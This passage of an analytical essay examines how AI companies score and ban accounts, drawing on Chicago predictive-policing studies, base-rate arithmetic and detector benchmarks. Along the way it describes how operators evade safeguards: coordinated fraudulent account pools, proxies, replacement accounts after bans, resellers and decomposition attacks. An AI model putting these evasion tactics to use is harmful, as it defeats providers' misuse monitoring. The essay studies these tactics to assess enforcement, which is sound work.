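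Later versions looked quite different. When the police released a dataset covering 398,684 people, Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that the co-arrest network was missing and had apparently been dropped. The police had published eight variables:

- age at the most recent arrest
- times the person had been the victim of a shooting
- times they had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
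- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for narcotics
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- an unexplained "trend in recent criminal activity"
- gang affiliation

Age accounted for roughly 89% of the variation in scores. The police later said they had removed gang affiliation too, because it was not very good at predicting involvement in shootings, even though other forces, including London's, built whole databases on it. Without the associations, the score still did not measure conduct and mostly ranked younger people above older ones.

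### Thousands of accounts under common control

AI companies have used links between accounts mostly to find accounts that belong together. The largest known cases involve distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of covertly distilling Claude, against Anthropic's terms, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that generated over 16 million exchanges.

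In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators. The letter attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. By September, Anthropic was attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and describing campaigns by seven Chinese developers in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

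| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Accounts, where disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
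| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not disclosed |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added together.

The figures in the June letter work out to about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer can easily send that many, so a company that checked the accounts one at a time might well have found nothing odd about most of them. Checking the content might not have helped either. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

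A combination of traits tied the accounts together. Anthropic mentions correlated internet addresses, shared payment methods, technical details attached to requests, and traffic synchronised across accounts, as if someone were spreading a single workload among them. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The investigators needed further evidence to connect the accounts to a particular developer. In Moonshot's case, details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and in MiniMax's, the timing matched the company's product plans.

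Where traffic goes after a ban can also be evidence that accounts are connected. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Unrelated customers would have no reason to take over each other's work.

Anthropic has described this evidence but not published the underlying records, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It also used the February accusations to argue for export controls on advanced chips. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar allegations in a joint report. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), they named six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's September account. The joint report is useful support, but it may not be independent, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

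Whether Anthropic named the right developer matters less for account enforcement. Thousands of accounts with false identities that send the same prompts in coordination are almost certainly one operation, whoever is paying for it. Anthropic can close them on that basis, without any theory about which kinds of people have links to each other.

### The shared office

A trait shared by several accounts is good evidence that one actor controls them only if unrelated people rarely share it. For example, sixty tenants in an office building might use the same internet address. If one of them runs a fraud, the address links the other fifty-nine to the fraud too, so it is almost worthless as evidence that a single actor is behind the accounts.

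Combining several traits helps, but less than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose two random accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of sharing each of three traits: an internet address, a payment card and a distinctive style of prompt. If these were independent, all three would match by accident once in a million pairs. But two colleagues at a small firm could match on all three every day because they use the office connection, the company card and the team's prompt template. These matches all result from having the same employer, so a system that counts them as three separate clues will wrongly flag the colleagues as a fraud network.

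Better evidence would come from patterns that colleagues' accounts don't show. Colleagues work on different problems, and if the company suspends one of them, the other's usage doesn't suddenly double. Mistakes could also become more harmful. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect distillation. If they share details of suspect accounts as well as general patterns, a firm that one company mistakes for a fraud network could have trouble with all three.

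### The reseller's customers

A reseller poses the opposite problem, because many people can use one account. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The shared proxies were a sound reason to suspect a common operator, but the account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had worked on the application for about an hour.

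Closing the account was reasonable because the operator was reselling Claude without permission, but it would have been unreasonable to give all the customers a high risk score because one of them worked on poxviruses. The same applies to large proxy networks. Anthropic found one network of over 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The same-actor link between those accounts identifies the operator, while the customers are only associated with each other.

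Some people behind such accounts don't know they are using Claude. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers, who thought Moonshot's Kimi model was answering them. Criminals also use stolen credentials. In one case they used a company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the key's record showed their activity rather than the owner's. A company has to establish that an account has only one user before it can treat the account's history as one person's conduct.

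### The university laboratory

One member of a twelve-person virology laboratory might ask a model how to make a virus spread more easily. Her eleven colleagues share her employer, network and field, and many of their questions will resemble hers. These similarities would exist in any virology laboratory, so they are weak evidence against her colleagues.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Restricting everyone with such an affiliation would therefore have affected mainly harmless research, and there are separate objections to using nationality as a signal. In another case the affiliation was more informative. A classifier had already blocked help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus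 more transmissible, and the planned site was a military research institute. The combination led Anthropic to investigate further, and it found a platform built to evade its controls. Helping to decide where to investigate seems the right use of an association.

In laboratories, it is also sometimes hard to tell a same-actor link from an association, because members work together. If four accounts are editing the same application, the company has good reason to read their records as one project, but it cannot assume that all four people know what the project is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

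### The company and its employee

In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology firm, posting as alpinisme, reported that about 70 colleagues found their Claude accounts suspended one Monday morning. Each had received an individual email, so the writer first searched their own recent activity for a cause. The writer later suspected that one person's behaviour was responsible, and wondered whether conversations about fertiliser had played a part. Anthropic had not replied a day and a half later. This is one side of the story, from an anonymous writer, and the cause is unconfirmed.

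All 70 people worked for the same company, but if the writer's guess is right, that link was little evidence that the offender's colleagues took part in the misuse. Suspending everyone would make sense if the company had directed the misuse, or if the investigators could not tell which user was responsible. Otherwise, Anthropic could have suspended one account and monitored the rest.

The firm also had a separate API account with the same administrators. The writer says that account kept working and that the firm received a renewal bill for it. If Anthropic had concluded that the firm itself was dangerous, it would probably have closed that account too.

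## How accurate a risk score can be

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 accounts, and dangerous users run 100 of them. Its risk score flags 90 of those 100, along with 1% of the harmless accounts. Because there are so many harmless accounts, that 1% comes to 9,999, and almost all the flagged accounts are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
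| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

These numbers are made up, but any company that looks for a few dangerous users among many ordinary ones faces the same problem.

### Measures of accuracy

*Recall* is the share of dangerous users that the score flags, which is 90% here. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless users that it flags, which is 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are dangerous. Of the 10,089 flagged accounts, 90 are dangerous, so precision is 0.9%.

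A 1% false positive rate sounds as if 1% of the flags are wrong, but in this example more than 99% of them are. The reason is the low *base rate*, the share of all accounts that dangerous users run, which is 1 in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the company would wrongly flag about 1,000 accounts, and precision would rise to about 8%. Better recall would help much less. A score that caught all 100 dangerous users but still flagged 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of 1%.

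Overall accuracy, the share of accounts that the score classifies correctly, is misleading when misuse is this rare. The score in the table classifies 99% of accounts correctly, but a score that never flagged anyone would classify 99.99% correctly.

A score is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 10% of the accounts it puts at a 10% risk turn out to be dangerous. A calibrated score can still be useless. If 0.01% of accounts are dangerous, a score that gives every account a 0.01% risk is perfectly calibrated, but the company can't use it to decide which accounts to worry about. Many scores are not probabilities at all. Ines's 22 points were enough to trigger extra checks, but nobody could tell from the number whether she had a 1% or a 50% chance of being dangerous.

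### When a flag justifies a restriction

The company needs that probability to decide what to do about an account. In the rule already applied to delays and bans, *p* is the chance that a flagged user is dangerous, which for the flagged group as a whole is the precision. With *B* as the harm a restriction prevents and *C* as the harm it does to a harmless user, the restriction is justified when

p > C / (B + C)

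Suppose asking for identification does an average of 5 units of harm to a harmless user, because most people lose a few minutes and a few have no suitable document. Suppose it also prevents an average of 95 units of harm when the user is dangerous, after allowing for those who pass the check anyway. The request is then worthwhile when *p* is above 5%. The ban considered for Ines, with 200 units of harm if she was harmless and 300 units prevented if she was dangerous, needed *p* to be above 40%.

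If the false positive rate is 1%, *p* is 0.9% and neither restriction is justified. If the rate is 0.1%, *p* is about 8%, so the company should ask for identification but not ban anyone based on the flag.

Combining the two formulas gives the highest false positive rate at which a restriction still makes sense:

f < r × b / (1 − b) × B / C

The limit is about 0.17% (one harmless user in 580) for the identity request and about 0.0135% (one in 7,400) for the ban.

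The rule justifies bans too easily because it compares them with doing nothing. If the company could ask for identification instead, a ban would prevent only 205 more units of harm by a harmful user and would do 195 more to a harmless one. A ban would then be justified only if the probability that the user is harmful were above 49%.

The rule also adds up harms without regard to who bears them. When the feared harm was an engineered pathogen, the threshold for a ban fell to about 1%, which would let the company ban almost 100 harmless people to stop one dangerous person. Someone who thinks people should keep access to a service unless they have probably misused it will reject that ban, even if the arithmetic is right.

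Checking flagged accounts a second time can raise *p* a lot. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the dangerous accounts among the 10,089 and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 dangerous accounts and 100 harmless ones, a precision of 45%. This result holds only if the second check doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first. A reviewer who just rereads Ines's questions about ransomware may well make the same mistake as the classifier, but one who sees her contract with the hospital has new information.

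### Predicting who will be shot

Policing is a good test of how accurate scores for named people can be. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used Chicago police records to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Their model was separate from the police's own Strategic Subjects List.

The researchers started with 12.7 million records from 1999 to 2019 and worked out which ones belonged to the same person. They kept the 643,975 people who had been arrested at least once, or had reported being a victim at least twice, in the 50 months before a prediction. For each prediction they calculated 1,411 features, such as the person's age, their arrests for armed robbery in the past two years, and recent arrests among people connected to them. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds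 a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

Heller and colleagues trained their model on earlier periods and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018. This is a stricter test than Green's team used for its model of the Chicago arrest network. Heller and colleagues point out that Green's model relied on some ties that appeared in the data only after the prediction date, and that Green's team tested the model on the same data they used to fit it.

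| Group | Share shot within 18 months |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone in Chicago | 0.2% |
| Everyone in the test | 0.9% |
| The 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk | 11.5% |
| The 500 people with the highest predicted risk | 16.6% |

Of the top 500, 83 (16.6%) were shot, a rate 106 times that of the city as a whole. Some accounts give a lower figure because Heller and colleagues reported 13% in an earlier draft.

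This is strong evidence that police data can identify people in unusual danger. Still, 417 of the 500 were not shot. Under the made-up costs above, a *p* of 16.6% would justify asking for identification but would be far too low to justify a ban.

AI companies would probably find it harder to reach even that level, because they are looking for something rarer. If 1 in 10,000 accounts were dangerous, and a score flagged accounts that were 106 times as likely as average to be dangerous, its precision would be about 1%.

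The model's recall was low. The 500 people with the highest scores included 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims, and the top 4,244 included 11.5%. A third of all victims had too little contact with the police to be in the test. Among scored victims, those in the top 4,244 averaged 2.1 arrests in the previous year, compared with 0.2 for the rest. The researchers suggest that the model may be better at telling people apart when it has more, and more recent, information about them. An AI company would also have little information about a new account, including one opened by a user it had just banned.

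### What the model learned from

The researchers retrained the model without certain features to see which ones mattered. When it used every feature, 486 of the 4,244 people it ranked highest were victims. Without data on people's own arrests, the number fell to 432. Removing only the data on their associates made little difference, but removing both kinds of data cut the number to 383.

So a person's associates provide some information, but most of it is already in the person's own record. If the same is true of AI accounts, a company that knows what Ines has done with a model would learn little more from knowing who Ines's colleagues are. Associations would be more useful for accounts with almost no history, although *p* might still be too low to justify doing much.

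Simple models also did fairly well. A linear formula with ten features found 419 victims, or 86% as many as the full model. A company that wants to explain its scores might therefore lose less accuracy than it expects.

### Why victims are easier to count fairly

Heller and colleagues' most important choice was to predict who would be shot instead of who would be arrested for shooting someone. In the first half of the 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in under half of homicides and fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings. A model trained on those arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to arrest. If police arrested Black shooters more readily than white ones, the model could overestimate the risk that Black people would shoot someone. The researchers could not have measured this error, because most of the shooters are unknown.

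Police records are much more complete for shooting victims than for offenders. Most people with gunshot wounds get medical care, and healthcare providers in Illinois must report firearm injuries to the police. Surveys of people in jail have found that almost all of those who had been shot sought treatment, though a few victims may still avoid hospitals because they distrust the police. Heller and colleagues have a similar objection to a 2019 study by Wheeler and others, which predicted a mixture of shooting someone and being shot.

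With the better outcome, the model was well calibrated by race. Its average predicted risk for Black people was 2.2 times that for everyone else, and they were shot at the rate it predicted. For Hispanic people with the highest scores, it may have slightly overestimated the risk. Leaving race out of the model hardly changed the results.

A score can be well calibrated for a group and still be used unfairly. The model produced a score for 78% of Black men who were later shot, but for only half or fewer of the victims in other groups. A programme for the 4,244 people with the highest scores would serve mostly young Black men and almost no women, and would probably miss many victims of domestic violence. The model could also rank people wrongly within a group. If police made more arrests in one Black neighbourhood than in another with the same amount of crime, residents of the first could get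 higher scores even if the average score for Black people was correct.

The researchers argue for using the predictions to offer social services. They put the social cost of a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million, so the 83 injuries among the top 500 cost about $191 million. A programme that halved the risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person, even though most participants would never have been shot. Offering a place to someone who doesn't need it wastes money but is unlikely to hurt them. Extra police attention could infringe their liberty, and the study gives no evidence that future victims are also future shooters.

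An AI account ban records a decision by the company, which may be right or wrong. In that respect, it is more like an arrest than a gunshot wound. A score trained on past bans could therefore reproduce the company's mistakes along with its good judgements.

### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

The most detailed public data on the risk scores of AI accounts comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the users' actions to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

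Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these parts instead of multiplying them, so that a zero on one part would not make the whole score zero. A beginner who accidentally produced a working computer worm could therefore get a high score without intending any harm. They say the scores are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". The scores aren't probabilities of misuse either, so a score of 60 can't be compared with the 40% probability needed for a ban.

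The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The increase may partly reflect better detection, but Guru and colleagues also saw more users asking for help with operations inside networks they had already broken into.

Several traits that investigators usually rely on were weak guides to risk. The correlation between a user's technical skill and the rest of their score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. For the number of techniques a user employed, the correlation was 0.27. The group behind a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users had more than 30. Whether someone used the chat interface, the API or a coding tool also made no clear difference.

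The strongest marker was lateral movement, in which an attacker spreads from one computer to others on the same network. The 54 users who got help with it scored 10.5 points higher on average than the others. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method itself, which gives lateral movement and similar techniques the most weight.

Guru and colleagues expect the content of requests to become less informative too. As more attackers ask for help with live operations, the most dangerous ones will stand out by the software they build to let a model carry out many stages of an attack by itself. A score whose weights were set using data on last year's attackers could therefore become less accurate even if its formula stays the same.

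The study included only banned accounts, which limits what it can show about accuracy. Correlations among banned users may differ from those among all users, and the study has no harmless accounts for comparison. Of the 832 banned users, 560 (67%) developed malware, but the share of people asking for help with malware who are dangerous could be much lower. If 67 of the 100 dangerous users in the earlier example asked for such help, along with one in every 1,000 harmless users, only about 6% of the people asking would be dangerous. The other 94% would include Ines and other security researchers.

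### From messages to accounts

Detectors that classify single messages have had more testing, and account scores depend on them. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detectors with six general-purpose language models that were just asked whether a prompt was harmful. Its benchmark, BELLS, had 990 ordinary prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards. The prompts covered 11 kinds of harm.

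The best general models outperformed all the specialised detectors. These models are now old, and current ones may do better, but the figures still show how a detector's test results translate into precision. The last column of the table assumes that 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
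| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79% to 90% | 6.2% | About 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61% to 76% | 0.7% | About 1% |
| NeMo, a specialised detector from Nvidia | 80% to 86% | 18.9% | About 0.04% |

The ranges cover direct requests and jailbreaks. NeMo's false positive rate is especially uncertain, at plus or minus 14.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V3 ranked fifth overall in the benchmark, but it has the highest precision of these four when harmful prompts are rare, because it flagged so few harmless ones. A company that chose its detector by overall ranking could get many more false alarms.

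An account score can be more accurate than a detector that looks at one message at a time, if the detector's mistakes are random. Suppose a harmless user sends 100 messages, each with a 1.5% chance of a false flag. There is a 78% chance that at least one gets flagged, so a single flag is a poor reason to restrict an account. If the company waits for eight flags, only about one such user in 7,000 will reach that threshold by chance. If the detector catches 87% of openly harmful messages, a criminal who sends 20 of them will get about 17 flags.

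But a detector's mistakes are usually not random. If it misclassifies security research as crime, it will wrongly flag Ines every day. She may get 20 false flags in 100 messages while a novelist gets none. Raising the threshold to eight will help the novelist more than it helps her.

An overall false positive rate can hide this problem. Suppose 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless users are security researchers, and the score flags 1,000 of them and no other harmless users. The company could truthfully report a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though it was flagging one in five of those researchers. It should calculate the rate separately for the kinds of specialist it is most likely to mistake for criminals.

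Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that looking at an account's history also shows promise against decomposition attacks, in which no single message has to look harmful.

### How common misuse is

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too low for some kinds of misuse. If 5% of accounts were misusing a model, the score described at the start, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would have 83% precision.

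Anthropic has published a figure that looks like a base rate of about this size. In an October 2026 filing for its planned stock market listing, the company estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, before it limited or ended their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) cites an amended filing that puts total revenue for the period at $33.2 billion. The estimated share is therefore $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

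A share of revenue can be very different from a share of accounts. About 11,900 large customers provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones provide the other 26%, according to the investment research site Sacra. At those averages, 6% of revenue could come from fewer than 1,000 large customers or more than 9 million small ones. The share of customers breaking the rules could therefore be anywhere from about 0.002% to 23%.

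A customer who breaks the rules is not necessarily dangerous. The estimate includes violations of Anthropic's commercial terms as well as its usage policies, so it probably covers resellers and developers who copied the model, alongside people who used it for crime. It counts spending only by customers that Anthropic identified as violators, including any it misjudged. The company warned that the figure could change as its monitoring improves, and that some users may return through replacement accounts.

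The base rate, and so the precision, will differ between kinds of misuse. Reselling and unauthorised distillation may be common enough for a score to find them reliably, especially because they leave links between accounts. People planning a biological attack are presumably far rarer. The harm would be so great that the threshold rule might allow restricting an account at a very low *p*, but most of the people restricted would be harmless biologists.

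### What companies have not measured

In 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues noted that outsiders could not test the monitoring systems that large AI companies use. OpenAI has since published the recall of its monitors for some of its models, but those figures are for conversations, not accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the precision or recall of their decisions about accounts, measured against independently established outcomes. Counts of banned accounts don't show accuracy, because a company that banned people at random could also report a large number. Successful appeals reveal some mistakes, but only among people who appealed.

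Precision would be fairly easy to measure. A company could pick 500 flagged accounts at random and have outside investigators decide which ones were dangerous, based on evidence that did not go into the score, such as contracts and employers' statements. Some cases would remain uncertain, but even a rough estimate would be enough to tell a precision of 1% from one of 50%.

Recall is much harder to measure because it depends on the dangerous users the company missed. In the opening example, 10 of them are among 989,911 unflagged accounts, so investigators who picked accounts at random would find about one for every 99,000 they examined. A company can instead have testers imitate attackers and count how many it catches. This measures recall only for the methods the testers think of, and real attackers may use others.

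## Whether acting on a score prevents harm

A company that knew the precision and recall of its risk score would still not know whether using the score prevented any harm. That depends on what it does about the people it flags. Roughly,

harm prevented = n × q × e

where *n* is the number of people flagged, *q* is the average harm each of them would otherwise cause or suffer, and *e* is the share of that harm that the response prevents. A better score raises *q* but does nothing for *e*. If *e* is zero, even a perfect score prevents nothing.

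In March 2013, Chicago's police unintentionally tested whether acting on a risk score prevents harm. They sent district commanders the first version of the Strategic Subjects List, which had 426 names, and let the commanders decide what to do about it.

### What officers did with the list

Saunders and colleagues, who evaluated the pilot for the research organisation RAND, interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 police districts. They also attended 17 of the meetings at which commanders answer to their superiors for crime in their areas. In 33 of the 48 presentations they watched there, nobody mentioned the list, and in six more it was mentioned but not discussed. In the other nine, senior officers gave some advice. One suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences, because they were released immediately, and to find ways to detain them for longer. The researchers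 saw no sign that anyone followed up.

Seven districts sent officers to find the people on the list, usually at home. Ten gave officers the names and told them to make contact if they noticed someone on the list, and five did some of both. Only one district had a formal programme, in which the commander or a deputy visited listed people or their families to warn them of the danger, along with someone from a non-profit that arranges services for ex-offenders. These visits covered less than 5% of the list.

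For nearly everyone else, being on the list just meant more contact with the police. Listed people were about 50% more likely than similar unlisted people to have at least one contact card, an officer's record of an encounter, in the following year. Some of the increase may reflect more encounters being recorded, since officers ordered to make contact also had a reason to record it. Saunders and colleagues doubted that this counted as a prevention strategy at all.

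### How the researchers built a comparison group

The police would not choose people for the list at random, although random selection would have allowed the cleanest test. A strict cut-off would have been the next best option, because people just above and just below it would have been nearly alike. But districts with few high-scoring residents listed people with lower scores, and headquarters staff also used their own judgement. As a result, many people who were not on the list had scores similar to those of people who were.

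The researchers drew their comparison group from 17,754 people with an arrest record and at least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim. For each person, they estimated *p*, the probability that the police would list someone with that record, and assigned a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with a 50% chance of being listed counted as one person, and someone with a 10% chance as a ninth of a person. The weighted group closely matched the listed people in age, race and number of arrests, but it was only as informative as a sample of 273 people. Its average risk score was still lower than that of the listed people (209 against 269), so the researchers adjusted for that separately.

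Weighting can't correct for information the police had that wasn't in the database. Headquarters staff chose names partly using intelligence. If they tended to choose people they already suspected of violence, those people would have been more likely to be arrested for a shooting even if they had not been on the list.

### What happened to the people listed

The table shows how likely each outcome was for listed people, relative to the comparison group, in the year after the list came out. A value of 1 means no difference. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

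| Outcome | Relative likelihood | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether people were shot or killed, but the study's estimates are consistent with anything from a fall of more than half in the risk of being shot to a rise of three-quarters. *Individuals*, an entry in the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's catalogue of policing research, classes the study as rigorous and its outcome as "No evidence of effect". That label is fair, but the study is too small to show that the list had no effect.

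Acting on the list could not have prevented many killings of the people on it. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago between March 2013 and March 2014, three were on the list. A listed person's risk of being killed that year was 0.7%, about twice the risk for other people with a link to a homicide victim and well over 100 times the risk for residents with no criminal record. In the formula, *n* is 426 and *q* is 0.7%, so perfectly protecting every listed person would have saved about three lives. Acting on the list might also have saved others by stopping listed people from shooting someone, but the evaluation found no sign of that.

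Homicides across the whole city were already declining before commanders had the list. They fell by about 3.9 a month when the list was introduced, but when Saunders and colleagues repeated the calculation with false starting dates, they found a larger fall for every month from October 2012 to March 2013.

The only clear difference was in arrests for shootings, but the numbers were small. Police arrested nine listed people, compared with five in the matched group. Because the researchers tested five outcomes, there was up to a 7% chance of at least one result this strong by luck.

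If the effect is real, the list probably did not drive people to violence. The researchers found no surge in shootings by listed people, and extra contact with officers explained almost none of the difference. The police offered a simpler explanation, that after a shooting they looked for suspects in the list, even though the model behind it was built to estimate who would be killed. This may have helped them solve shootings. It may also have drawn suspicion to people because their names were on the list, and the study counted arrests, not convictions.

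### Later versions and the end of the list

The police department replied that the study had tested an early model the department no longer used. According to the developers, 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Later lists also gave each person's risk factors, to help officers choose a response. The first list had not separated people who might shoot someone from people who might get shot, although a visit that makes sense for one group could be useless or harmful for the other.

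Of the two changes, the risk factors better address the evaluation's findings. The pilot failed mainly in *e*, while the 29% is a claim about *q*. Officers didn't know what to do with the 426 names, and choosing better names would not have fixed that. The police stopped using the list in November 2019, shortly before the city's inspector general published a critical review.

### Offering jobs and therapy

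READI Chicago also tried to find the people most at risk of gun violence, but offered them an 18-month job, other social support and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts behind harmful reactions. A statistical model picked out some of the men, and people who knew the men and their neighbourhoods, such as outreach workers, referred others. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men. Random assignment avoids the weakness of the RAND study, because hidden differences between the groups can arise only by chance.

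The men identified for the trial were in extreme danger. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months. About 55% of the men offered a place started the programme.

The researchers' primary outcome was an index of three measures: being the victim of a shooting or homicide, arrest for a shooting or homicide, and arrest for other serious violence. The index did not change by a statistically significant amount, so the main result was inconclusive. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but after an adjustment for testing several outcomes the p-value was 0.13, meaning that a programme with no effect would produce a result at least that strong about 13% of the time.

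The results were much better for men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number of times they were victims fell by 43%. Both results remained significant after the adjustment. Bhatt and colleagues had chosen to analyze this group separately before they saw its results. It is still a subgroup of a trial whose main result was not significant, and another trial might find smaller effects.

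Among the men whom outreach workers referred, the gains were concentrated in those with higher predicted risk. The researchers suggest that people and algorithms may choose participants better together than either does alone. A model can estimate how much danger a man is in, while an outreach worker may know whether he is ready to accept a job. If that is the explanation, the outreach workers improved *e* as well as *q*. This result is tentative, though, because it comes from an even smaller group.

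*Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, states that shootings declined, a stronger claim than the main result supports. The summary puts the programme's benefits at 3.8 to 18.8 times its costs, depending on how many of the social costs of a shooting are included.

The two studies covered different men in different years, so they don't prove that jobs work better than police visits. But a man who didn't need READI could turn it down, while a man put on the police list unnecessarily got more visits from officers.

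### Taking away the tool

An AI company can act more directly than either of these by banning the user. A police visit doesn't limit what a person is able to do, and a job programme works only if the person changes. A ban removes the user's access to the model at once, whatever they intend, so for harm that requires the model, *e* could in principle be close to 100%.

In practice, some banned users will find another way. The 40% threshold for banning Ines, which weighed 300 units of harm prevented against 200 done, assumed that no criminal got around the ban. If a share *d* of banned criminals do the same harm anyway, the ban is justified only when

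p > 200 / (300(1 − d) + 200)

If half of them get around it, the threshold rises from 40% to 57%. If 80% do, it rises to 77%.

Being able to switch to another company's model also reduces the harm a ban does to innocent users. But criminals have more ways around a ban than innocent users do, because criminals are willing to use a false name or a stolen login. Evasion therefore tends to increase the share of innocent users among the people a ban keeps out, even if the score was accurate.

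The simplest way for a user to regain access after losing it is to open a new account. That account has no record, so the company has to rely on links to the old one to recognize the user. A large operation can keep replacement accounts ready, as the one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba did. Limiting how many accounts one identity document can verify makes replacing accounts more expensive, at least for people without a supply of documents.

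A stolen account can be more useful to an attacker than a new one because it comes with the owner's good record and perhaps their access tier. OpenAI's security keys are meant to prevent such theft, but only some of its programmes require them.

Acting alone, a company can't stop someone it has banned from using a rival service, which will usually treat them as an ordinary new customer. Companies could share the names of people they ban, but then someone banned by mistake at one company could be refused by the others too.

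Open-weight models are the hardest to control. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer has no account to score and can't take the copy back. If the best open-weight model can already do what a banned user wants, the ban does little more than inconvenience them. If it can't, the ban works until an open-weight model catches up. Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, an approach that suits a restriction that works only for a time. Bans are therefore most useful against harm that requires abilities only the newest models have.

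Bans can still prevent some harm. Each of these routes takes time, money or skill, so a casual offender may give up, and a user who returns may get caught again. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how many banned users come back, so nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate *d*.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

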